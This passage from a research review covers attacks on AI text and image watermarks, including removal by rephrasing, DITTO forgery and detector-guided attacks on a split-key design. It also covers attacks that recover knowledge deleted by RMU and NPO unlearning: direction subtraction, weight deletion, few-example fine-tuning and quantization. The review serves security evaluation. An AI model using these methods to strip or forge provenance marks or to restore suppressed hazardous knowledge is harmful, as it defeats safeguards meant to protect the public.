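| Token editing (SA) | Replaces single tokens, guided by the victim model's token scores | 85% | 29% |
| Paraphrasing (DIPPER) | Uses a model trained to paraphrase | 82% | 59% |
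| Guided search (RW) | Tries many small rewrites and keeps those that preserve quality | 79% | 36% |

Targeted rewriting removes the most watermarks, but full rewriting does best when the resulting text must also be usable. On these prompts, full rewriting had the best average for each of the six watermarks, and it also led overall when the required grade was 2 or 4. It is the simplest of the five attacks because the attacker only asks another language model to reword the text and needs to know nothing about the watermark. Keeping the watermark's design secret therefore does little to prevent removal.

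The contrast is sharpest for SynthID. In the web-text tests on Llama and Qwen, token editing removed the watermark from 186 of 191 detected texts, but only 49 of the results had adequate quality. Full rewriting removed it from 178 of 192, and 170 were adequate. Targeted rewriting did slightly better than full rewriting on Qwen, with 87% against 85%, but its rate on Llama was only 43%.

An attack can score low on the stricter measure because the detector misses watermarked text even before the attack, rather than because the watermark is robust. On the general instructions, full rewriting removed SynthID from 112 of the 113 detected texts from the same two models, and 104 of the results were adequate. The score was still only 52%, compared with 85% on web text, because the detector had already missed 87 of the 200 texts. In the most extreme case, SIR, the detector flagged almost no watermarked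 text on these prompts, so every attack scored zero.

The ranking also depends on Prometheus, which might score the smooth prose of another language model higher. But BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to the original text, also ranks full rewriting first for every combination of watermark and model on the web-text prompts. Li and colleagues found 254 empty, repetitive or irrelevant outputs, and full rewriting still led when they excluded these. They had no human graders, so the share of adequate texts is less certain than the removal rates.

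Stealing the watermark's preferences helped surprisingly little in removing it. Li and colleagues compared five stealing attacks on four versions of KGW. The best, B4, trains a substitute model on the watermarked model's outputs and uses it to guide the rewriting. It produced adequate unmarked texts in 60% to 83% of cases, and the best general attack did so in 59% to 80%. B4 was clearly better on one version and within three percentage points of the general attack on the other three. The attack by Jovanović and colleagues removed 75% to 88% of the watermarks but left adequate text in only 41% to 53% of cases.

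### Why removal rates for SynthID differ

Ng and colleagues report a far lower removal rate for SynthID. They generated 100 texts per watermark from prompts written by ChatGPT and tried nine simple attacks. These included swapping, deleting or replacing words, translating the text into another language and back, and paraphrasing with two ready-made models. The best attack on SynthID, paraphrasing with a model called Pegasus, succeeded on 14% of the texts. Replacing words with synonyms succeeded on 11%, and translation on 2% or 3%.

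| Test | Attack on SynthID | What counts as removal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Pegasus paraphrase | A score below 0.5 | 14% |
| Li and colleagues | Full rewriting, web text, two models | A detected text falls below a threshold of 0.510 to 0.523 | 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DIPPER paraphrase | The text falls below the threshold for 1% false alarms | 81% to 93% |
| Zhang and colleagues | DIPPER with stolen preferences | The text falls below the threshold for 1% false alarms | 96% to 99% |

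Much of the gap comes from the definition of success. Ng and colleagues count a removal only if the score falls below 0.5, but their unmarked texts have a mean score of 0.501 and a median of 0.500. About half of unmarked texts would fail this test, so even an attack that completely removed the watermark would succeed only about half the time.

A detector in normal use needs a higher threshold to avoid flagging innocent writers. The spread of the unmarked scores suggests that a threshold of about 0.522, close to those in MarkSec, would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The texts with synonyms averaged 0.510 with a standard deviation of 0.009. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about nine in ten of these texts would have escaped detection at that threshold, rather than the reported 11%. But their quality was poor, with the average number of grammatical errors rising from 2.3 to 24.4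 per text.

The same problem affects the results for Unigram, where Ng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it brought z below 0. Pegasus did this in 23% of cases. They conclude that Unigram resisted attack best of the three watermarks they tested, although the highest success rate against SynthID was only 14%. After the Pegasus paraphrase, no Unigram text had a z above 3.54, so a detector with a threshold of 4 would have missed all of them.

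The attacks also differed in how far they lowered the average score, a measure that doesn't depend on a detection threshold. Pegasus lowered the SynthID average only from 0.563 to 0.538. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, watermarked texts averaged 0.569 or higher, and DIPPER alone lowered this to between 0.505 and 0.508. Adding stolen preferences lowered it to about 0.50, the score expected for unmarked text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of applying the preferences considerably damages the text, so their highest removal rates may be lower if the texts also have to pass a quality test like MarkSec's.

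The 14% figure is therefore poor evidence that SynthID resists removal. It means that ready-made tools rarely push the score below that of a typical unmarked text, but an attacker doesn't need to push it that low.

The third watermark that Ng and colleagues tested hides a cryptographic signature in the text so that anyone can check it without a secret key. All nine attacks, including simple word swaps, removed it every time, because the detector has to recover the signature from the exact tokens.

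### Forgery

Learning which tokens a watermark favours matters more for forgery than for removal, since a forger has to reproduce the watermark and cannot succeed by rewording alone. Li and colleagues tested two forgery attacks on four versions of KGW, with 100 forged texts for each. One, De-Mark, probes the victim model token by token to work out which tokens it favours. Its forgeries carried a stronger mark than genuine watermarked texts, and the detector accepted 98% to 100% of them but recognised only 56% to 80% of the genuine texts.

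Only 47% to 64% of these forgeries were accepted and also reached a Prometheus grade of 3. This failure rate is weak protection, because an attacker who wants to blame a company for a harmful message can generate several forgeries and publish the best one.

De-Mark had more access than an ordinary user in this test. It used about 20,000 queries and the victim model's token scores, which a provider can withhold. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) also ran a version that estimates the preferences from repeated outputs alone. The detector still accepted 82% to 96% of its forgeries at a setting meant to allow 1% false alarms, so withholding the scores would not have stopped the attack.

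The attack by Jovanović and colleagues did much worse when other researchers repeated it against KGW. The detector accepted 0% to 1% of the attack's forgeries in the MarkSec test, 6% to 19% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, and 10% to 42% in those by An and colleagues. The three teams used different models and settings, and two were comparing the attack with one of their own. Researchers usually tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so these figures may understate what the attack can do.

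DITTO, the attack that An and colleagues propose, needs neither token scores nor knowledge of the watermark's design. It exploits the fact that a model trained on watermarked text picks up part of the watermark, which researchers call radioactivity. The attacker collects about 10,000 outputs from the victim and trains a smaller open model on them. They then compare the logits of the small model before and after training. Averaged over many contexts, the differences due to subject matter should mostly cancel out and leave the preferences that the watermark introduced. The attacker calculates one average for all contexts and separate averages for particular preceding words, and combines them into a correction. Finally, they add a multiple α of this correction to the logits of an untrained model as it writes:

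new logits = original logits + α × correction.

The table shows how many texts the detector accepted at the 1% setting. In each row, the forging model was a smaller model from the same family as the victim.

| Watermark and task | Victim | Genuine texts | DITTO forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, book reports | Llama 8B | 75% | 70% |
| KGW, book reports | Llama 3B | 79% | 99% |
| KGW, creative writing | Llama 8B | 82% | 93% or 76% |
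| KGW, creative writing | Llama 3B | 68% | 86% |
| SynthID, creative writing | Llama 8B | 98% | 84% |
| SynthID, creative writing | Llama 3B | 97% | 89% |

The paper gives two different figures for one of the KGW cases. Its false-alarm setting was also less strict than it appears, since the detector accepted 6% to 15% of the unmarked texts from the forging models. Even so, most of the forgeries in the table passed. Extracting the preferences clearly helped, since training without that step got only 38% to 43% of the SynthID creative-writing texts accepted. In one comparison, acceptance also fell from 70% to 49% when An and colleagues trained on 4,000 outputs instead of 10,000.

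Attempts to forge SynthID's watermark in book reports failed. The detector accepted 13% and 6% of the forgeries from the two forging models, compared with 9% and 7% of their unmarked texts. This contradicts An and colleagues' claim that DITTO can learn any artificial statistical pattern. Zhang and colleagues also had little success in forging SynthID, with 4% to 13% of texts accepted. One reason may be that the tokens SynthID favours depend on the four preceding tokens, so the attacker sees few examples of each context. Forging SynthID seems possible for some kinds of text, but there is much less evidence for this than for forging KGW.

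DITTO still worked, though less well, when the victim model came from a different family than the attacker's model. An and colleagues used small Llama models to imitate KGW-watermarked text from GPT-OSS 20B and Phi-4 14B, and the detector accepted 43% to 55% of the forgeries.

DITTO's reported text quality also calls for caution because An and colleagues measured it by perplexity, which is low when another language model can easily predict each next word. Fluent text has low perplexity, but so does repetitive text. Forged book reports imitating Llama 3B had a perplexity of 2.44, against 4.28 for the genuine ones, which could mean better prose or more repetition. An and colleagues did not report a test like MarkSec's, so it is unclear how many of the accepted forgeries a reader would find convincing.

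## Deployed watermarks and the question of a public detector

The researchers who attacked text watermarks on their own models could run the detector and count their successes, but someone who attacks a commercial watermark depends on the checks the company allows. For images, this is often a public tool. According to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*, anyone can upload an image, video or audio clip to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made or altered it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a public checker that the company opened for images in May 2026 and extended to audio in July. Anthropic, which began watermarking the text of its Claude models in 2026, lets only approved organisations check for the mark.

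### Attacks on Google's image watermark

In April 2026, a developer using the name Aloshdenny claimed to have reverse-engineered SynthID, the invisible watermark in images from Google's AI models. According to the Italian technology news site Punto Informatico, he had Gemini generate 200 all-black or all-white images, amplified their contrast and saturation, and averaged them. Any variation in a blank image must come from the watermark or from noise. Averaging 200 images shrinks random noise by a factor of √200, or about 14, while a pattern that all the images share keeps its full strength. Aloshdenny identified frequencies that carry the watermark and then tried to remove them.

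He conceded that he had not erased the watermark and had at most made the decoder fail. Google spokesperson Myriam Khan said it was incorrect to claim that the tool could systematically remove SynthID watermarks.

Both statements can be true, and neither shows how well the attack works. If the decoder returns no result, a person checking the image doesn't learn that AI made it, and the NeurIPS contest would have counted that as a removal. Judging the attack requires figures on how often this happens with ordinary pictures and how much the attack damages them, and Punto Informatico reports neither.

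There is more evidence for an attack from the University of Waterloo in Canada, which Kassis and Hengartner presented in *UnMarker* in 2025. They call it the first practical universal attack on image watermarks. The attacker needs no feedback from the detector and no knowledge of the watermarking method. A watermark has to be invisible and survive cropping and shrinking. In the university's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*, Hengartner argues that only a change in the image's frequencies, meaning how pixel intensities vary across the image, can satisfy both requirements. An attacker can therefore disrupt the frequencies without knowing which watermark the image contains.

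*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), which proposes a watermark meant to resist the UnMarker attack, describes two forms of the attack. Against watermarks in an image's fine detail, UnMarker searches for small pixel changes that make the image's spectrum differ as much as possible from the marked original's. Watermarks such as StegaStamp lie in broader, smoother patterns, and changing pixels one by one may miss them or visibly damage the image. Against these, UnMarker uses filters that recalculate each pixel from its neighbours, adjusting them until whole patches of the image differ from the original.

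United Nations University reports that UnMarker reduced detection of SynthID from 100% to around 21%, and that no watermark in the tests kept a detection rate above 43%. A detection rate below 50% can be better than chance, contrary to the university's claim. If a detector flags 43% of marked images and 1% of unmarked ones, a flag is strong evidence of a watermark. But the detector would miss most marked images, which is a problem for a provider that promises to label its output.

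Part of UnMarker's success may come from cropping. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) retested UnMarker on images with the Tree-Ring watermark, generated from 100 prompts. One version of UnMarker left about 96% of the images detectable without cropping, but only 18% with 10% cropped away. Cropping probably disrupts Tree-Ring in the same way as the contest winners' sideways shift. The researchers who ran the retest have a rival attack, and their result is weak evidence about SynthID.

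### Claude's text watermark and the removal tools

The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. In July, Anthropic and about 190 others had signed a code of practice on marking. Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* (2026) reported Anthropic's plans on 11 August. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explained the method three days later. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, the tournament method described earlier. The watermark consists entirely of word choices and adds no hidden characters.

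By then, developers were offering tools to remove the watermark. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026), which relays a report by Bleeping Computer, mentions a project with over 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which does not affect a watermark made of word choices. Removing that kind requires substantial rewriting. Guillaume Meyer, the developer of one popular tool, admitted that this part of his tool did not work yet.

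The Indian Express' *How developers are trying to remove Anthropic’s AI text watermarks* describes Meyer's tool as using an AI model to produce several rewrites, swapping in synonyms and slightly reorganising the text. If that model adds its own watermark, the rewritten text will carry it. Milis and colleagues considered the tool for a paper in October. They describe a character clean-up, which they call unnecessary, followed by rephrasing with a commercial language model. They consider the second step equivalent to the rephrasing attack in their own tests. If the tool now works as described, it probably removes many watermarks, because rephrasing does.

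No outsider could confirm this in August because Anthropic had not released a detector. There may also have been no watermarked text to test on, since Anthropic was still writing about "future Claude models" on 14 August. A month later, *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know* (Bergmann, 2026) listed Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 as already watermarked. Developers could have tested their tools on an open model with SynthID-Text and their own key, as academic researchers do. Those tests would have provided good evidence about the method, but not about Anthropic's settings.

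In August, Anthropic promised to offer a detection service "soon". By early December, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection was in private preview. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply, as can some businesses that must check their own Claude output. Stellman (2026) writes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for the mark. Researchers could now test the removal tools, but only if Anthropic lets them use the detector.

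Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark in place and a complete rewrite to remove it. Short passages, factual statements and code carry less of it. Anthropic warns that the watermark may also be unreliable with six older models when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words. Even a clear detection shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. If a student writes an essay and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry the watermark because Claude chose every word of it.

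### What a detector gives an attacker

Companies have usually kept text detectors private for fear that attackers would edit a text, check it and edit again until it passed. In October 2026, Milis and colleagues, from Meta and the University of Maryland, measured how much such checking would help attackers, in the experiment that produced the earlier table of access levels. They attacked only their own watermarked models. Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, answered the 1,000 questions from Reddit in about 360 tokens on average.

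Their main watermark was Gumbel-max, which Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. Anthropic places its own watermark in the same family. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a random-looking number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives a token probability p, the software calculates

r^(1/p)

for each candidate and picks the one with the highest result. Suppose "grey" has a probability of 0.6 and an r of 0.5, while "overcast" has a probability of 0.3 and an r of 0.9. The results are about 0.32 and 0.70, so "overcast" beats "grey" here. With other keys or other preceding words, r changes, and on average each token wins exactly as often as its probability dictates.

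The detector recalculates r for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − r). The sum averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in watermarked text, because winning tokens tend to have a high r.

An attacker with a yes-or-no detector can rephrase a text more and more freely and keep the first version that the detector does not flag. This raised the removal rate from 70.4% to 81.4% and changed the texts slightly less on average. With token scores, the attacker could steer every word choice away from the watermark and almost always succeeded.

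Attackers who replaced 10% of the words in a human text forged the watermark in 56.3% of cases when the detector returned token scores, but almost never when it returned only a yes-or-no verdict. A human text usually starts so far below the threshold that a yes-or-no detector keeps returning "no", and the attacker can't tell which replacements helped. Token scores show the effect of every replacement. An attacker who has to work these scores out from a p-value needs at least twice as many queries.

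Milis and colleagues also tested the green-list watermark, and they tested both it and Gumbel-max with one key and with two. When attackers could see token scores, forgery by rephrasing worked 78.6% of the time against the one-key green list, compared with 20.8% for Gumbel-max, but forgery by replacing 10% of the words worked against that green list only 1.3% of the time. Attackers who saw only a yes-or-no verdict forged at most 1.1% of the texts in any of the four versions.

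Changing the rephrasing model can help an attacker remove a watermark more than having a yes-or-no detector does. Without a detector, Qwen2.5-3B removed the two-key Gumbel-max watermark 82.0% of the time. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from a different family, removed it 99.1% of the time, also without a detector, but altered the texts more.

### The split-key proposal

Milis and colleagues propose giving the public a detector that can read only half of the watermark. The provider has two keys, one public and one private. For each token, the software picks one of the keys effectively at random, with equal odds, to guide the choice of token, so about half of the tokens carry the public signal and the rest carry the private one.

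The public detector scores a text with the public key alone. The provider scores it with both keys and averages the results into a combined score. An attacker who follows the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one, so the provider calculates the difference between them,

T = public score − private score.

The two keys are interchangeable in an untampered text, watermarked or not, so T should be close to zero. Removal guided by the public detector makes T negative, and forgery makes it positive.

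The provider then tests whether T is further from zero than chance would explain. Each token has its own difference between the two scores, and in an untampered text each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The software flips the signs at random 50,000 times and recalculates T each time. If only three of these random values are at least as high as the real T, the p-value is (1 + 3) / (1 + 50,000), or about 0.00008. This is below the limit of 0.001, so the provider concludes that someone has forged the watermark.

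The provider runs the two tests in order. The second test checks for forgery if the combined score indicates a watermark, and for removal if it doesn't. An unmarked text can fail either test, so its overall risk of a false flag is about two in 1,000.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded against the split-key version of Gumbel-max. The last column gives the share that got past both of the provider's tests.

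| Attack | Fools the public detector | Fools the combined score | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no detector | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Removal by rephrasing, token scores | 100% | 100% | 63.4% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words, no detector | 31.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Removal by editing 10% of words, token scores | 99.8% | 79.3% | 32.4% |
| Removal by editing 20% of words, no detector | 62.5% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
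| Removal by editing 20% of words, token scores | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Forgery by editing 10% of words, token scores | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| Forgery by editing 20% of words, token scores | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |

An attacker who rephrases the whole text does better without the public detector, because following its scores leaves evidence of tampering. The scores do help an attacker who wants to change only a tenth of the words. Forgery using the detector succeeds less than a fifth of the time, but the same methods would almost never succeed without it.

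Only the provider, or a partner it trusts with the private key, can run the tampering test. Someone who pastes a forged text into the public detector will see it confirmed as genuine, as happened with 99.3% of the forgeries that changed 20% of the words. The tampering test therefore helps a falsely accused company clear its name afterwards, but readers may already have believed the forgery.

Halving the signal also makes the public detector weaker. On full-length answers, it caught 91.0% of untampered watermarked texts, while the combined score caught 98.3%. On the first 100 tokens of each answer, the public detector caught 24.6% and the combined score 57.7%. For Gemma-3-4B, whose word choices are more predictable, the figures were 1.6% and 6.4% at the normal setting. Milis and colleagues suggest that people could use a public detector to check whether an AI agent wrote an email they received.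 Many emails are no longer than 100 tokens, so the detector would often miss the watermark.

### Attackers who expect the tampering test

An attacker who knows about both tests can try to beat them by editing a little past the point where the public detector changes its verdict. Stopping at that point usually doesn't move the combined score across its threshold, and editing much further creates an obvious imbalance between the keys. Milis and colleagues simulated attackers who overshoot the public threshold by a chosen factor. The public detector flags a text when its p-value is below 0.001. With a factor of 100, a forger edits until the p-value is below 0.00001, and someone removing the watermark edits until it reaches 0.1.

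These attackers could see the public p-value and the token scores. The table gives the share of attacks that passed both of the provider's tests, with edits limited to 20% of the words.

| Overshoot factor | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by editing | Forgery by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.1% | 8.8% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 94.9% | 30.7% | 44.7% |
| 1,000 | 98.7% | 0.6% | 28.8% |

The best forgery rate, 44.7%, is more than double the 18.8% achieved by an attacker who ignored the tampering test. Milis and colleagues conclude that forgery stays "mostly detectable", but against the best attack only a narrow majority of forgeries are detected. Attackers can't see the private score, so they have to guess a good factor. They could improve the guess by practising on a copy of the system with their own keys.

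Using a detector also helped rephrasing more than the paper suggests. With a factor of 100, rephrasing with a detector succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 81.7% for rephrasing without one, which changed the texts about as much. The paper describes this gain of 13 percentage points as a slight improvement.

A yes-or-no detector helps a careful attacker much less than one that returns a p-value. With no p-value to aim for, the attacker counts the edits needed to change the verdict and then makes a multiple of that number, such as 20 edits if the verdict changed after 10. Attackers who could change up to 40% of the words defeated the provider in 10.3% of cases when they stopped at the first change of verdict, 53.7% when they doubled the edits, and 75.3% when they ignored the detector and used the whole allowance. For the same amount of damage to the text, the detector's feedback gave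 only a small advantage.

The tampering test caught none of these yes-or-no attacks, because random edits damage both signals equally. The protection came entirely from the private half of the watermark. The test also doesn't help against attackers who learn the watermark from a large collection of outputs, since they learn both signals. In the paper's experiments, these attackers could forge most texts when the watermark depended on the two preceding tokens, but at most 3% when it depended on three.

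A yes-or-no detector therefore carries the least risk of the designs tested. A provider could also limit the number of queries, or answer at random when a text is close to the threshold. Milis and colleagues suggest both measures but did not test them.

### The cases for and against secrecy

OpenAI held back a text watermark partly because it feared that developers might reverse-engineer it and build tools to defeat it, Tarantola reported in Digital Trends in 2024. OpenAI also had commercial worries. Tarantola cited *Wall Street Journal* figures showing that 69% of ChatGPT users expected such a tool to be unreliable and to cause false accusations of cheating, and 30% said they would switch to another chatbot if OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI began extending its marking to text in the EU on 5 October 2026, to comply with the AI Act.

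Preventing removal is a weak reason to keep a detector secret, since the tests show that an attacker can remove a watermark without the detector by having another model rephrase the text. Preventing forgery is a better reason. An attacker can use a detector that shows scores to put a company's watermark into somebody else's words, and the split-key design catches only about half of the careful attempts. But this is an argument against publishing scores, and a company can offer a public detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict.

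False accusations are harder to prevent. If a university checked 20,000 essays written without AI, a detector that wrongly flags one in 1,000 would flag about 20. The Indian Express raises the possibility that employers will reject candidates because of a detector's result. A public tool would give such results to many people who don't know that a watermark can come from translation or heavy editing. Restricting access lets fewer people make this mistake but doesn't rule it out. Educational organisations are already among those that can apply for Anthropic's detector.

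Without access to a detector, outsiders can't check the claims made for the removal tools or Anthropic's own statement that light editing probably leaves the watermark in place. Giving researchers private access partly solves this, but Anthropic still decides who may test its product.

Milis and colleagues also make a practical case for openness. Each provider has its own key, so a platform checking a text of unknown origin needs access to every provider's detector. If providers published even half of their keys, anyone could combine the detectors into a single service. The proposal comes partly from Meta, whose TextSeal watermark already uses two keys. Other companies would have to add a second key to theirs, though the researchers got similar results with split versions of SynthID-Text and the green-list watermark.

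Some uses may not need a detector for arbitrary text. Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of a Dead Internet*, complain that many proposals fail to say who may add a watermark or check for one. They point out that the person checking often controls part of the model's prompt. For example, someone who suspects that an online account is a bot can send it a message and examine the reply. The paper's interactive watermarks use this control, but they wouldn't help a teacher with a finished essay or a company accused over a forged quotation.

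## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Once a developer publishes an unlearned model's weights, anyone can question the model, retrain it and look at its inner workings, whereas outsiders can't check Claude's watermark without Anthropic's detector. It is hard to tell whether an attack has recovered knowledge that was still in the model or taught it again.

### The WMDP benchmark

Most tests on dangerous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

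Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public test of how to build a weapon could help someone build one, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous part, lies close to it or is one component of it. To check whether these questions can stand in for more dangerous ones, Li, Pan and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, before and after unlearning.

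Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and usually between 22.6% and 27.4% on the biology questions. The tester normally compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, and counts the most probable letter as the answer, even if the model would have refused or written nonsense. This can reveal knowledge that a conversation would not, but it also gives full credit for a correct letter that is only slightly more probable than the other three.

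A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a model that scores high is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### How RMU changes a model

Li, Pan and colleagues also developed an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers called activations. RMU retrains a few early layers on two collections of text. The forget set covers the dangerous subject, and the retain set contains harmless text such as Wikipedia articles. Training reduces this loss:

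loss = average over the forget set of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖²

Here M(t) denotes the activations of the model in training at token t, and M₀(t) those of the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the training pushes activations along it, and α sets the weight of the second term. The double bars denote distance. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards the same meaningless values, and the second penalises any change to the activations for harmless text.

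Suppose activations had only two numbers and c·u were (6, −8). The squared distance from a dangerous token's activations of (2, 1) to this target would be 4² + 9² = 97. Training reduces this distance by moving the activations towards (6, −8), and the later layers receive noise. Moving a harmless token's activations from (3, 0) to (3, 1) would add 1 × α to the loss, so training tends to leave them unchanged.

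*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) measured how the unlearning method RMU affected Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. RMU reduced the model's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, but reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

RMU also damages some harmless uses, which the average does not show. When Łucki and colleagues asked the RMU model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands and then produced gibberish. They found that certain keywords trigger the noise. In one question, the first fragment of the word "virulence" triggered it, and it continued in every later token.

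RMU may not have removed the knowledge, because it changed only three of Zephyr's 32 layers and left whatever the others stored in place. Li, Pan and colleagues looked for surviving knowledge in a model treated with CUT, the forerunner of RMU. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations could predict the right answers only slightly better than chance. An automated search for a jailbreak also failed after 2,500 steps, although it had needed fewer than 50 against the original model. But the search used only one question from each of two subjects, and nobody had adapted it to the defence.

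### A measure of recovery

Researchers can express the success of an attack as the share of the lost accuracy that it restores:

recovery = (attacked − unlearned) / (original − unlearned).

Suppose a model scores 64% before unlearning, 30% afterwards and 57% after an attack. Unlearning removed 34 percentage points and the attack restored 27 of them, so recovery is 27 / 34, or about 79%. Recovery is 0% if the attack changes nothing and 100% if it restores the original score.

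Some papers instead divide the score after the attack by the original score. In this example, this gives 57 / 64, or 89%. The ratio makes attacks look stronger than they are, because guessing every answer would give 25 / 64, or 39%. Neither formula shows where the restored points came from.

### Attacks with full access

Łucki and colleagues assumed the attacker has white-box access to the unlearned model. They also assumed the attacker has the original model or can make an equivalent by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

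Li, Pan and colleagues, who designed RMU, assumed an attacker who can only query the model, so some of these attacks go beyond their threat model. But they also recommended unlearning to companies that let customers fine-tune a model through an online service. They argued that an unlearned model would be safer even after a jailbreak because the knowledge would be missing. Attacks that show the knowledge is still in the weights are directly relevant to that argument.

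Besides RMU, Łucki and colleagues tested negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that makes unwanted answers less likely than they were in the original model. For comparison, they also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, which they used to make the model prefer refusals to dangerous answers. They used the RMU designers' own model but trained the NPO and DPO models themselves, so specialists in those methods might have produced stronger defences.

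The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, with recovery in brackets, calculated from the published scores.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% (6%) | 38.6% (26%) | 48.2% (56%) |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the question | 53.9% (70%) | 46.0% (47%) | 49.0% (58%) |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% (70%) | 40.4% (31%) | 50.4% (62%) |
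| Subtracting a direction from the activations | 64.7% (101%) | 45.1% (45%) | 50.7% (62%) |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% (94%) | 47.4% (51%) | 57.3% (81%) |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% (92%) | 52.7% (66%) | 57.0% (80%) |

Łucki and colleagues found the direction to subtract by comparing the activations of the original and unlearned models on dangerous text. The average difference at each layer shows what the unlearning had added. Subtracting it while the model runs restored RMU's full original score without changing any weights, and it only had to be subtracted at the three retrained layers. This fits RMU's training objective, which adds noise in one direction. A version of the attack that estimated the direction without the original model still reached 54.6%, a recovery of 72%.

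The deletion attack targeted weights that mattered for dangerous text but not for general ability. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights restored 70% of the lost accuracy. Deleting weights is unlikely to teach a model biology, so this is good evidence that much of the knowledge had survived unlearning.

The fine-tuning result attracted the most attention because the attack needed only ten examples. The paper describes these examples as unrelated, but they came from the retain set, which by design doesn't overlap with the forget set but does contain general biology. The attack reduced MMLU accuracy by less than two points. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models regained their original scores.

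RMU did worse than ordinary refusal training against every attack except reading the intermediate layers. NPO resisted the attacks best overall, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy to 52.1%, a loss of six points compared with one point for RMU. NPO's resistance may therefore come partly from general damage to the model.

### Two other tests from 2024

Two other papers from 2024 introduced tests that are still useful. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger gave the attacker some of the unlearned facts and tested whether fine-tuning on them brought back others. They chose facts that nobody could work out from one another. Knowing one stranger's birthday, for example, doesn't help anyone guess another's. If training on the first set restores the second, the model must have kept the second set in some form. The attack brought accuracy back to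 88% of its level before unlearning. This is a share of the original accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the recovery figures in the table.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge through quantization, which means rounding a model's weights to save memory. Unlearning methods with a retain term usually change each weight only slightly, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33 and the compressed format can store only 0.3 and 0.4, both values round to 0.3. The paper reports that models unlearned with these methods retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits per weight.

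Quantization adds no information about the forgotten subject, so the models can't have learned the answers from it. It also requires no hostile intent, since companies often compress large models for practical use, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). A developer who tests only the full-precision version may therefore approve a model whose compressed copies still have the knowledge.

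### What prompts alone can recover

Someone who can only send prompts to an unlearned model cannot fine-tune it, delete weights or subtract directions, because these attacks require the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service. Łucki and colleagues tried paraphrasing, translation into less common languages and similar simple jailbreaks on the RMU model, but none helped much. They also gave the model the beginning of a correct answer to continue, but it still produced gibberish.

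The optimised prefix falls between these two kinds of attack, because a user can put it in front of a question but Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find it. They tuned their prefixes on six questions, and the best one worked across the whole biology set. In another test, they used the model's activations to decide where to disturb the text of each question. This brought the RMU model within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of a larger RMU model, though they had not been designed for it. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weaker protection if an attacker can practise on an open model unlearned in the same way.

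A much-repeated figure suggests that ordinary prompts are nearly as effective. According to this claim, attackers recovered between 72.8% and 84.3% of the forgotten information from models with a "forget quality" above 0.91. It comes from Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, and combines results that do not belong together:

| Method | Forget quality | Attack success rate |
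|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
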